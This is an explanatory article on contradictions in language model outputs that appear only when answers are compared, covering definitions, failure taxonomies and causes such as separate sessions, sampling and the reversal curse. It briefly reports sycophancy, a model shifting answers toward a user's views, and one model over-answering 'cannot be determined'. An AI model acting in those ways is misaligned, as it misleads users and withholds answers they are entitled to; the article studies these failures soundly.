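# Latent inconsistency in language model outputs: contradictions that show only when answers are compared

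## What is a latent inconsistency?

A latent inconsistency is a conflict between answers that appears only when someone compares them. Each answer looks sound on its own. The answers may come from one language model or from one system built from several models.

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text in its context window, which includes the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Earlier text influences each new token, but no separate step checks a finished sentence against the sentences before it. Each session, or conversation, has its own context window and starts without the text of earlier sessions unless the product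 copies some of it across. A model asked the same question on Monday and Tuesday may therefore have no access on Tuesday to its Monday answer.

### Three claims about a market

Suppose a model writes in a report that a market was worth $4.0 billion in 2024, grows 10% a year, and will reach $8.0 billion in 2027. None of these figures looks odd on its own. But at 10% a year, $4.0 billion grows to only about $5.3 billion in three years (4.0 × 1.1³). Rounding does not explain the difference, since even $4.05 billion growing at 10.5% a year comes to less than $5.5 billion.

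Any two of the claims can be true together. If only the forecast is false, the market reaches $5.3 billion in 2027. If only the growth rate is false, the market doubles in three years, which takes growth of about 26% a year. If only the 2024 figure is false, the market was about $6.0 billion in 2024. The arithmetic proves that at least one claim is false, but not which one, and all three could be.

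Claims are jointly satisfiable if they could all be true together. The three market claims are a minimal conflict set because they cannot all be true, but removing any one leaves a consistent pair. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the term from logic, minimal unsatisfiable subset, and proves that comparing claims only in pairs can miss such conflicts. A repair changes or withdraws claims until those that remain are jointly satisfiable. Deleting any one figure from the market report is an equally small repair, but if only one figure is wrong, two of the three possible deletions remove a true claim and keep the false one.

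Answers seldom arrive as tidily as three numbers. Before anyone can compare them, each has to become a commitment, meaning a claim that the answer binds the model to, in a form that allows comparison with other claims. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a file of premises and a bundle of five to eight related questions, each asking whether some statement follows from the file. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the negation, and "unknown" commits it to nothing. After question t the model's whole position is

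Bₜ = P ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₜ

where P stands for the premises, each c for the commitment from one answer, and ∧ for "and". The answers are consistent as long as Bₜ could be true. A contradiction enters at the step where Bₜ₋₁ could still be true and Bₜ could not. It is tempting to blame the answer at that step. In the market report that would be a mistake: whatever the order of the claims, the last one to arrive breaks the set.

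### What counts as a contradiction

In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a "hard contradiction" strictly enough for an automatic judge to apply. They used the definition to count faults in the final answers of hybrid-thinking models, which have one mode that reasons at length before answering and another that answers at once. The judge must locate two specific passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured in the same way. The passages must be incompatible, and the answer must neither withdraw one of them nor offer it as a mere alternative. For example, an answer contains a hard contradiction if it counts six circles in an image and then lists three on the left and four on the right, or if it derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and ends with x = 5.

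Statements contradict each other only if they apply under the same conditions. The market report contains no contradiction if the $4.0 billion covers Europe and the $8.0 billion covers the world, if one figure is in constant dollars and the other includes inflation, or if the 10% describes past growth and the forecast assumes faster growth. If the report doesn't define its figures, a reader can't tell whether they conflict.

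Wang and colleagues apply their rule to pairs of passages inside one answer. A slightly wider version also covers the market report and answers from different conversations. It defines a contradiction as two or more statements about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot all be true and none of which has been withdrawn. A model cannot withdraw an answer it gave in another session if it has no access to that text, so each answer still stands for the user who received it.

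Much of the research uses looser definitions, or none. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of "consistency"; some definitions contradict each other. Two common ones are logical consistency, which means that a model's decisions obey rules such as negation (if a statement is true, its negation is false), and semantic consistency, which means that the model makes the same decision when a question is reworded.

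This looseness matters when reading results. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of long machine-written fiction, includes among its examples of consistency errors a doctor who twice reads a patient's blood pressure off the display of a stethoscope. The two sentences agree with each other, but stethoscopes don't display blood pressure, so under the strict definition this is a factual error.

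### Errors, corrections and other things that differ

A contradiction is a conflict between claims. A reader who understands the claims can find it without the knowledge of the world needed to find a factual error, which is a single false claim. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the test set for *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They define a factual contradiction as a conflict with verifiable facts and a logical inconsistency as a conflict between claims or reasoning steps within one response. They score the two separately because a response can contain both. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a taxonomy of faults in deployed systems, also lists self-contradiction as a separate class.

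Checking for inconsistency can miss errors, and checking accuracy can miss inconsistency. A report that gives $4.0 billion, 10% and $5.3 billion is consistent, but every figure in it could be wrong. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) illustrates this with a model that answers in two languages. If the model gives the same wrong answers in both, it is perfectly consistent but has zero accuracy. If it scores 60% in each language but fails on entirely different questions, the scores match, but on 80% of the questions it is right in one language and wrong in the other. Evaluations therefore need separate measures of accuracy and consistency. Per-question accuracy is the share of single questions a model answers correctly, and set-level consistency is the share of groups of related questions whose answers fit together.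 Comparing a model's answers with each other cannot expose a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

A text can openly correct an earlier claim without contradicting itself. If the market report later states that the 2024 figure should have been $6.0 billion, the old claim no longer stands, and the remaining three are consistent (6.0 × 1.331 is about 8.0). But everything that depends on the old figure must also be corrected. If a later table still uses $4.0 billion to calculate market shares, the report contradicts itself again.

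New information can also legitimately change an answer. If a user supplies audited accounts halfway through a conversation, the later estimate should differ because it rests on different evidence. The user's opinion alone should not change the answer. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user appears to believe. Each reply may look coherent in its own conversation, and only by comparing conversations can we see that the answer changed with the user's views when nothing relevant to the question had changed. *Position* therefore argues that developers should train and evaluate models on groups of related answers as well as on single ones.

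The remaining differences are in wording and detail. "$4.0 billion" and "4,000 million dollars" are the same claim. Hedged alternatives do not conflict either. In Wang and colleagues' example, an answer says an artifact is "possibly" from one Chinese dynasty but does not rule out the next. Differences in specificity are harder to dismiss. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 the same question about Linux file permissions more than once. Two responses recommended the same default settings, but only one advised stricter settings for private data. Both can be true, but a user who saw only the shorter one might end up less secure, so "harmless" here means only that the responses are logically consistent.

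### Where the conflicts occur

Within one text, the statements can be thousands of words apart. The market figures, for example, could appear in a summary, a methods note and a closing forecast. Li and colleagues asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and found, for instance, a patient who is Michael Johnson in the hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. The strict definition is awkward to apply to fiction, because in a mystery such a mismatch could be a deliberate part of the plot.

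In a conversation, the earlier of two conflicting statements has usually scrolled out of the user's sight. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, lists contradictions a model must avoid: conflicting financial figures, different dates for the same historical event, and dietary advice that goes against its earlier advice. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for automatic judges, deliberately produces subtler contradictions. Its instructions are to avoid obvious reversals and shift a qualifier instead, so that "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors". Taken literally, those two phrases are compatible, since a primary factor can be one of several. Whether they conflict depends on what the rest of each turn implies, so a strict checker (the model, classifier or logic solver that decides whether claims conflict) could reasonably judge some of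 these cases consistent.

Conversations also give direct evidence that detecting these contradictions depends on comparing turns. *VISTA* (2025), a method for verifying dialogue claim by claim, includes a trial on conversations in which a model's turn contradicts an earlier one. Giving the checker the full dialogue raised its F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, by 61.2 points for one strong model.

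When two contradictory answers come from separate sessions, there may be no reader who sees both. Kim and colleagues asked five models 270 security and privacy questions from real users, repeating each question ten times per model. One question was whether HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web connections, makes a site safe. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain. In another, it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality. *PICon* (2026), a framework for questioning chatbots that play a fixed character, clears the conversation and repeats basic questions, so the earlier dialogue cannot cause any remaining instability. Consistency between sessions varied widely across groups of characters.

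A latent inconsistency between agents involves statements from different parts of one system. A lead model may divide a pile of documents among several workers, each with its own context window, and write a report from their summaries. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files of 11 document-review tasks by changing a figure in some places but not in others. In their illustration, two workers read documents that give different revenue for the same company and year. One worker leaves its figure out of its summary, so the lead has no second figure to compare with the one it receives.

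The results are consistent with this. The delegating system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the two figures, it flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. The conflicts came from the documents, so the experiment measures whether a system notices incompatible claims it is given, not how often agents produce such claims themselves.

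### Proving an error without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare each answer with a correct one. For a forecast, or a summary of documents that nobody has time to read, there may be no correct answer to hand. A contradiction still proves an error there. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this in general form. Take questions x₁, x₂ and so on that stand in some relation P, chosen so that the true answers must then stand in a relation Q. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, a consistent model satisfies

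P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

and any violation means that at least one answer is wrong. Their example is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team wins the tournament without doing so. Someone who knows nothing about football can check that.

Comparing answers can reveal errors even in systems that outperform every human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine rather than a language model, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. The engine's evaluations range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.6% of the positions, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. At least one evaluation must be wrong in each of these cases, even though no human could say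 what the correct value was.

The proof works only if the rule holds without exception in the case being tested. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that have no exceptions, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that they could be sure of each one. A true answer must also exist, even if nobody knows it. If a model gives two incompatible replies about which of two dishes tastes better, this shows that the model is unstable, but it doesn't show that either reply is false.

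A model can pass a consistency check while making any number of errors, as long as its answers agree with each other. It can also pass by never committing to an answer. Under Salla and colleagues' scheme, a model that answers "unknown" to every question cannot contradict itself, but it gets wrong every question whose answer is in the file.

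## Where do taxonomies of language model failure place it?

Engineers classify the faults of language model systems with taxonomies, which name and define each failure mode. Recent taxonomies differ in whether they list self-contradiction and in which other failures they group with it. This matters because a team tends to count and fix the failures it has names for.

### Fifteen failure modes and a missing name

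The phrase "latent inconsistency" appears in the abstract of *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a taxonomy that Vaishali Vinay of Microsoft Security Research published in November 2025. The taxonomy covers whole applications, including the model, its prompts, documents and tools, and any other models it works with. It sorts fifteen failure modes into three groups of five by where the fault arises.

- Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is sound. They are hallucination (fluent but false content), logical inconsistency and self-contradiction, plans that collapse or loop, overconfidence, and failure to follow the constraints of the task.
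- Input and context failures arise before the model writes anything. They are ambiguous prompts, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), loss of earlier context, unfamiliar subject matter, and conflicting instructions.
- System and operational failures arise after the model has written its output. They are invalid tool calls, tools that break, communication breakdowns between agents, output that violates business rules, and quality lost through cost-cutting.

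None of these entries is named "latent inconsistency". The closest is "Logical inconsistency & self-contradiction", and readers have to infer that the two are the same. The abstract is loose elsewhere too. Five of its six examples of failure modes appear in the body under different wording. The sixth, version drift (a change in a model's behavior after its provider updates it), has no entry. Vinay discusses it only later, among the problems of running a model in production.

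In a four-sentence entry on self-contradiction, Vinay attributes the failure to a lack of "global memory consistency", meaning that the model produces each output independently of what it asserted before. When an agent contradicts an earlier commitment, joint planning with other agents collapses. Vinay describes the underlying flaw as "an unstable internal world-state" rather than a false fact, and it is hard to detect without comparing turns.

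This explanation fits separate sessions, where the model has no access to its earlier answer, but it fits a single conversation poorly because the earlier answer is usually still in the context window. The entry also covers models that repeat earlier steps, but repeating a step isn't a contradiction, and Vinay lists the same behavior again under looping.

Vinay compiled the list from published work, without transcripts, annotators or a stated rule for when two faults count as separate modes. The paper therefore gives no figure for how often self-contradiction occurs. Its introduction reports output divergence of more than 20–30% on multi-step reasoning tasks, but outputs can diverge without contradicting each other.

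The entry cites five sources, most of them on other subjects. Lim and Perrault (2024) evaluated how well a model identifies logical fallacies, which is a different skill from keeping its own answers consistent. Jain, Calacci and Wilson studied models that apply different norms in similar situations. Novikova and colleagues classify that work as research on nonlogical consistency, whereas Vinay cites it for logical inconsistency. Vinay also cites a paper by Ulmer and colleagues, on how models put uncertainty into words, alongside a figure that contrasts human and machine thinking.

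Vinay supports the point about comparing turns by citing *Factual Confidence of LLMs* by Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024). That paper compares methods of estimating how confident a model is in a fact, and finds that the model's confidence often changes when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Its abstract doesn't mention conversations or agents. The point is sound, but the VISTA trial described earlier, in which a checker did far better once it had the full dialogue, is more direct evidence for it.

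### What the borrowed codes cover

The fifth citation is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). Nine of the fifteen entries cite it, and six of those reuse the name of one of its failure codes. Unlike Vinay, Cemri and colleagues worked from traces (logs of complete, real runs) of systems in which several agents share a task. Six expert annotators helped them develop a taxonomy called MAST, and the version of the paper that Vinay cites gives rates for 14 codes across 1,642 traces.

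None of the 14 codes is self-contradiction. Four come near it:

- reasoning-action mismatch, in which an agent reasons toward one thing and does another (13.2% of failures)
- incorrect verification, in which a check fails to do its job (9.1%)
- loss of conversation history (2.8%)
- conversation reset, in which a dialogue starts over without good reason (2.2%)

Adding these up would not give a rate of contradiction, because they can include cases without two conflicting statements. For example, an agent that loses its history may just ask the same question twice, and an agent that says it will open one file but opens another has acted against its own statement.

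In one worked example from the MAST data, no agent notices a contradiction, and Cemri and colleagues file the case under two other codes. They file another case, a reversal, as loss of conversation history. The 14 codes therefore include some contradictions, but the published rates can't be used to count them. The rates also differ between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes shares based on about 200 traces: 41.77% for specification faults, 36.94% for misalignment between agents and 21.30% for verification faults.

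Vinay keeps the failure names borrowed from MAST but assigns them to different categories. MAST classifies both step repetition and loss of conversation history as specification faults, while Vinay classifies step repetition as a reasoning failure and lost history as an input failure. Vinay also moves conversation reset from misalignment between agents to system and operational failures. The behaviors are the same in both schemes, so the new categories reflect a different view of what causes them.

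### Conflict with the input, the world or the text itself

Hallucination researchers usually sort errors by what the false statement contradicts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, group 11 types under factuality, which concerns the outside world, and faithfulness, which concerns the instructions, the source material and the output's agreement with itself. Suppose the market report from the previous section is a summary of a client's file. If the file gives $6.0 billion for 2024 and the summary gives $4.0 billion, the summary contradicts its input. If the summary adds the client's country from memory and gets it wrong, it contradicts a fact about the world. If its three figures cannot all be true, the error is what Xu and colleagues call "Contradiction within Output Content", a type that also includes flawed reasoning.

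These types overlap. If the summary gives the correct $6.0 billion on page one and $4.0 billion on page nine, the later figure conflicts with both the file and page one. Xu and colleagues trained a detection model that labeled 83.05% of test items correctly but noticeably confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output. This overlap may be part of the reason.

Their data cannot show how common either type is, because they decided how many errors of each type to create. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o insert errors into correct outputs, filtered the results automatically and trained on about 90,000 examples. For the test set, two annotators checked each inserted error against its definition.

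*Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, an undated web survey, reverses the hierarchy by listing hallucination as one of seven kinds of consistency problem. Another is self-contradiction, which explicitly includes asserting a statement and later its negation, in one session or across several. Pres and colleagues likewise propose treating many separate failures as forms of inconsistency. Whether contradiction is a kind of hallucination or hallucination a kind of inconsistency is largely a matter of definition, but the choice affects the counts of each. A team that classes contradictions as hallucinations will tend to look for them one output at a time.

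### A writing fault filed under retrieval

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports, so they have many opportunities to contradict themselves. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) built DEFT, a taxonomy of their failures, from about 1,000 reports. Five language models from different developers proposed names for the faults they found. The team merged these into 51 concepts, and three experts labeled samples, discussed their disagreements and helped reduce the list to 14 failure modes.

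Contradictions fall under a mode called "Information Integration Failure", which makes up 2.91% of the failures. This mode covers factual contradictions, logical inconsistencies and unsubstantiated claims that arise when an agent combines several sources or stages of work. Because the figure includes unsubstantiated claims and is a share of all failures, it does not measure how often reports contradict themselves.

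In the OPPO team's worked example, an agent had to compare at least 25 tablet devices. Its report claimed to cover "25+ specific device models", but its specification tables listed only 14. The report also analyzed several prominent devices missing from those tables. Under the strict definition, the missing devices are an omission rather than a contradiction. The two counts conflict only if the tables were meant to be complete, which the rest of the report seems to imply. The team suggests that the agent had no master dataset to keep its sections consistent.

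The team files this mode under retrieval, the stage at which an agent gathers and combines evidence, although in the example the conflict lies between sections of the finished report. In its analysis of which faults occur together, the team links integration failure to chaotic structure and redundant content, both of which it files under generation. A separate retrieval mode, "Verification Mechanism Failure" (8.72% of failures), covers agents that don't cross-check critical or conflicting information. An agent that finds two revenue figures, checks neither and prints both could plausibly fall under either mode.

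To test whether people and machines apply the scheme alike, the OPPO team compared labels from four experts with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The averages were 0.82 and 0.85 for the two agents tested. These are good scores, but they cover only the broad categories of reasoning, retrieval and generation. They don't show that two people would agree on which reports contain an integration failure, let alone a contradiction.

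DEFT and Vinay's list also both draw on Cemri and colleagues. The OPPO team gave its model coders starting concepts taken partly from that work. Agreement between the two lists is therefore not independent evidence for a category.

| Scheme | Name for the failure | Where it goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinay | "Logical inconsistency & self-contradiction"; "latent inconsistency" only in the abstract | Reasoning failures | Published work; no rate |
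| Cemri and colleagues | No code of its own; some cases go under lost history or other codes | Depends on the code | 1,642 traces; no rate for contradictions |
| Xu and colleagues | "Contradiction within Output Content" | Hallucination, under faithfulness | Inserted errors; no natural rate |
| The OPPO team | "Information Integration Failure" | Retrieval | About 1,000 reports; 2.91% of failures, including unsupported claims |
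| Novikova and colleagues | Several types of inconsistency, logical and nonlogical | A property of several outputs together | Survey of research from 2019 to 2025; no overall rate |
| *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* | "Self-Consistency & Contradiction" | One of seven consistency problems | Web survey; no rate |

A finer division is possible for a single kind of text: Li and colleagues sort the consistency errors of machine-written stories into 19 subtypes.

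### One symptom, several causes

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four things that error analysis often mixes up: the errors people observe, the labels researchers choose for them, the underlying failure modes (which nobody can observe directly), and the interventions engineers can apply. Published taxonomies consist of labels. Arbuzov and colleagues call these labels a "noisy proxy" for the underlying modes and point out that they depend on how finely the researcher divides the errors.

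In the market report, the observed error is three figures that cannot all be true, and "self-contradiction" is a label for that error. The underlying fault could be an arithmetic mistake, two sources that disagree, or an early figure that had dropped out of the context window by the time the model wrote the forecast. A calculator would prevent the arithmetic mistake but would not resolve the disagreement between sources. If the conflicting answers come from separate sessions, the provider may also have updated the model, an engineer may have changed the prompt or the settings, or random token selection may have produced a different answer even though nothing had changed. Vinay discusses most of these causes, but under lost context and drift instead of self-contradiction.

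By this test, self-contradiction is a symptom. Cemri and colleagues also warn that similar surface behavior can have different root causes, and they classify the reversal mentioned above by its presumed cause, lost history. That is reasonable for someone who has the full log of a run, but a user who sees two conflicting answers usually cannot tell what caused the contradiction.

Classifying contradictions by cause can also miss some of them when the system's design changes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that keep their information private, maps its failure modes onto MAST. Three MAST codes have no counterpart: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. These codes require a shared process, but each agent here has its own context. Such agents can still contradict each other, like the two workers with different revenue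 figures in the earlier example. A taxonomy that lists contradictions only under lost history would have no category for these.

The label "latent inconsistency" is worth keeping even though it names a symptom. Preventing further contradictions requires knowing the cause, but a checker can flag conflicting claims, and a user can hold off acting on them, before anyone knows it.

More data would improve these lists, but slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that within one field of application, the number of distinct modes C found after T observed failures obeys

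C ≤ A + σ ln T

until it reaches the total number that the application allows. A and σ are constants. With their planning value of σ = 1.85, finding five more modes would take about 15 times as many failures. The value rests on the final counts of a few taxonomies, most with 8 to 20 labels, and nobody has yet measured how the count grows within one application. Even if the formula holds, it applies to failures that researchers can see in their data. If researchers read each trace on its own, reading a million of them will not reveal that two runs gave incompatible answers.

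### Counting a relation

Most entries in these taxonomies describe a fault in one output or one component, whereas a contradiction is a relation between statements. An invalid tool call, for example, is invalid regardless of what the model did in its other runs.

When one text contains all the statements, Xu and colleagues and the OPPO team apply the label to that text. Statements made in different sessions don't share a text. Xu and colleagues' detection model takes one task and one output, so it cannot record that today's output conflicts with yesterday's.

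The choice of unit also changes the rate, so a taxonomy that reports a percentage for contradictions has to state which unit it counts. Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question ten times, with nine yeses and one no. If the unit is the single answer, 10% are wrong if the majority is right, and 90% if it is not. If the unit is the pair, nine of the 45 possible pairs conflict, or 20%. If the unit is the whole set of ten answers, the only set is inconsistent, and the rate is 100%.

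Novikova and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they define consistency by relations between answers. In their survey, symmetric consistency means that a model's decision stays the same when two input texts swap places. Transitive consistency means that if a model labels X as implying Y and Y as implying Z, it also labels X as implying Z. But the survey found that researchers typically score outputs in pairs and average the results, and checking pairs would miss the contradiction among the three market figures. Novikova and colleagues call for standard definitions and taxonomies of consistency. A useful taxonomy would probably supplement the lists of single-output faults and record, for each contradiction, which statements conflict, where each came from and, if known, why they conflict.

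Vinay's design advice also works better for single outputs than for relations between them. The paper recommends standardizing inputs, using prompt templates with version numbers, validating intermediate results and monitoring how outputs change over time. Validation includes checks against a schema (a fixed format for the output) and "reruns for consistency". The market report would pass a schema check because each figure is a valid number in the right field. Rerunning one question can expose unstable answers, but not a conflict between answers to different questions. Vinay also calls for "consistent state representations", which are more relevant to such conflicts, but does not explain how to build them.

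The paper does not test any of this advice. Vinay acknowledges that research on dedicated verification layers is at an early stage, and the advice on monitoring is based on a study of changes in medical images. The most useful suggestion for contradictions may be to keep the prompt versions, retrieval logs, context snapshots and tool call records for every run. They would not reveal a contradiction, but once one was found, an engineer could use them to work out whether the context, the sources or the model had changed.

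## Why do language models contradict themselves?

Contradictions have several causes, and more than one can affect the same pair of answers. Some causes follow directly from how the software works, so they need no experimental proof. The evidence for others is a correlation or a few tests, often on small or old models.

### Separate sessions share no record

A model normally has no access to the answers it gave in other sessions. Two sessions share only the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so nothing makes the later answer agree with the earlier one.

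True statements cannot contradict each other, so a model contradicts itself only when at least one of its answers is wrong. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and its errors are random, it will get five related questions all right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). In the other 23% of cases, at least one answer is wrong and may conflict with the rest. Real errors are less random. One misconception can make all five answers wrong but consistent with each other, while an awkwardly phrased question can produce an error in just one answer. Much of a model's training also scores each answer separately, so an error that conflicts with another answer is penalized no more than one that doesn't.

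By design, a language model has no record of answers outside its context window, but nobody can say with confidence how many contradictions this causes. On the 390 groups of questions in Salla and colleagues' benchmark, set-level consistency was only 0.56 before the researchers applied repairs. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which covers eighteen models, reports that models affirm a conditional (if P, then Q) and deny its contrapositive (if not Q, then not P), although the two are logically equivalent. These results combine the effects of the missing record and of mistakes in reasoning. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same questions twice, once with the model's earlier answers in the context window and once without.

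### Sampling and wording

A model can also contradict itself when asked the same question twice. As *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* explains, the random choice of tokens often changes only the phrasing, but sometimes one choice changes the meaning of a sentence and, with it, the rest of the answer. If a model begins its answer with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

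Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls it, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Contradictions remain because rewording a question changes the tokens' probabilities. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of rewording at temperature zero on every model that allowed the setting. They wrote 350 base questions and four rewordings of each. One base question is whether the ground is wet, given the rule that if it is raining the ground is wet, and the fact that it is raining. One rewording replaces the rule with its contrapositive. Another asks whether it is "not the case" that the ground is not wet.

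GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly. If it had been as accurate on every version, with errors at random, it would have answered all five versions correctly for about 95% of the questions. It did so for 60.3%. It answered both the base question and its passive-voice version correctly 98.7% of the time, but this fell to 84.6% for double negatives and 72.4% for contrapositives. The inconsistency therefore came mostly from rewordings that changed the logical form. Those versions also take more reasoning to answer, so some of the inconsistency is due to their difficulty.

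Gu and Chen's measure is stricter than a test for contradictions, because a group of five answers passes only if all are correct. This explains an odd result with the larger GPT-5.4. Switching on its reasoning mode raised its score on stacked negatives from 50% to 94% but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. Under Salla and colleagues' scheme, such an answer doesn't commit the model to any claim, so these errors mostly show too much caution rather than contradiction.

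A model reads more than the user's question. Developers usually add a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), and they may tell the model to reason step by step before it answers. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, Subramaniam tested whether these settings affect how often models contradict themselves, using 120 pairs of logically related questions, six configurations and four models. The contradiction rate was roughly twice as high when the two answers came from different configurations as when they came from the same one.

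A doubling implies that about half the contradictions between configurations would have happened anyway. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Subramaniam's chi-squared test assumes independent checks. These checks reuse the same 120 pairs, so the p-value probably overstates the certainty. A company that runs one model behind both a support chatbot and an internal search tool should still expect more contradictions between the two configurations than a test of either would reveal.

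Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions between deductive answers, where the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, but increased them between abductive answers, where the task is to find the best explanation for some evidence. Abductive pairs were the most fragile overall, and step-by-step reasoning made them less consistent within one configuration and more sensitive to a change of configuration. One possible reason is that a deductive question has a single right answer that careful steps can reach, whereas several explanations may fit the same evidence and each chain of reasoning can lead to a different one.

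Reasoning does not reliably help with deduction either. When Gu and Chen told their two GPT-5.4 models to think step by step, consistency rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But switching on GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning mode raised its consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%.

Random sampling certainly causes contradictions. Gu and Chen found the effect of logical rewording in every model they tested. Only one study so far has reported the doubling across configurations.

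### Facts stored in one direction or one language

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they named the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to recall it in the other. In their tests with invented celebrities, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey through Time* and then fail to name the film's director.

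Not every sentence has a valid reversal. "A cat is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a cat, so a model that does not reverse that sentence is correct. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by a relation and its inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by", rather than by simply swapping the two names. If training presents A R B, the model should be able to produce A when given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹.

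Later work has traced the failure to word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to rule out an inability to understand inverse relations as the cause. Language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so a model that has read "Barrington" only before the film's title has never had to predict "Barrington" from the title. When the training data gave facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

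Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the same explanation by changing how models train. They showed each model most facts in both directions but held back the reverse of some, then tested it on the missing reversals. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero. They also tried two methods that hide words and train the model to fill them in. One uses a model that reads text in both directions, and the other gives an ordinary left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence.

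| Test facts | Model that reads both ways | Left-to-right model with gapped copies | Either method, if it never hides the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most because both methods work only if training sometimes makes the model predict the name that normally comes first. The other two columns are harder to compare with each other because, for the nonsense words and the celebrities, they come from models of very different sizes.

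A model that fails to recall a fact has a gap in its knowledge, and it contradicts itself only when it fills that gap with a conflicting answer. For instance, it might say in one session that Barrington directed the film, then name someone else in another session when a user asks who directed it. Coda-Forno and colleagues score only whether the model gives the right name, so their figures do not show how often this happens. The reversal curse also concerns facts that a model learned in training. Models use facts in the context window much more flexibly. Because the web states most well-known facts in both directions, the curse probably matters mainly for obscure ones.

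A model may also have better access to a fact in one language than in another. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a study of how well AI models answer questions about climate. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the study included a test of five models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). If the questions were the same in every language, the models on average answered at least one question in ten correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. Imperfect translation of the questions could account for part of that difference.

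### Early details in a long text

A model can usually read what it wrote earlier in the same text, but an early detail can still stop influencing what comes later. If the text outgrows the context window, the software may drop the oldest part. Some systems compress old text into a summary, which may omit the detail. In Zhang and colleagues' document-review test, a lead model that worked from its workers' summaries detected few conflicts between figures that different workers had read. Even when the detail is still in the window, it may have too little effect on the next token.

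Models most likely still had the earlier text in their context windows when they wrote the contradictions that Li and colleagues found in machine-written stories. A story of 10,000 words takes up roughly 13,000 tokens, which fits easily in a recent model's context window, so dropped text probably does not explain the contradictions.

To look for a warning sign, Li and colleagues measured token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when one token dominates:

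H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

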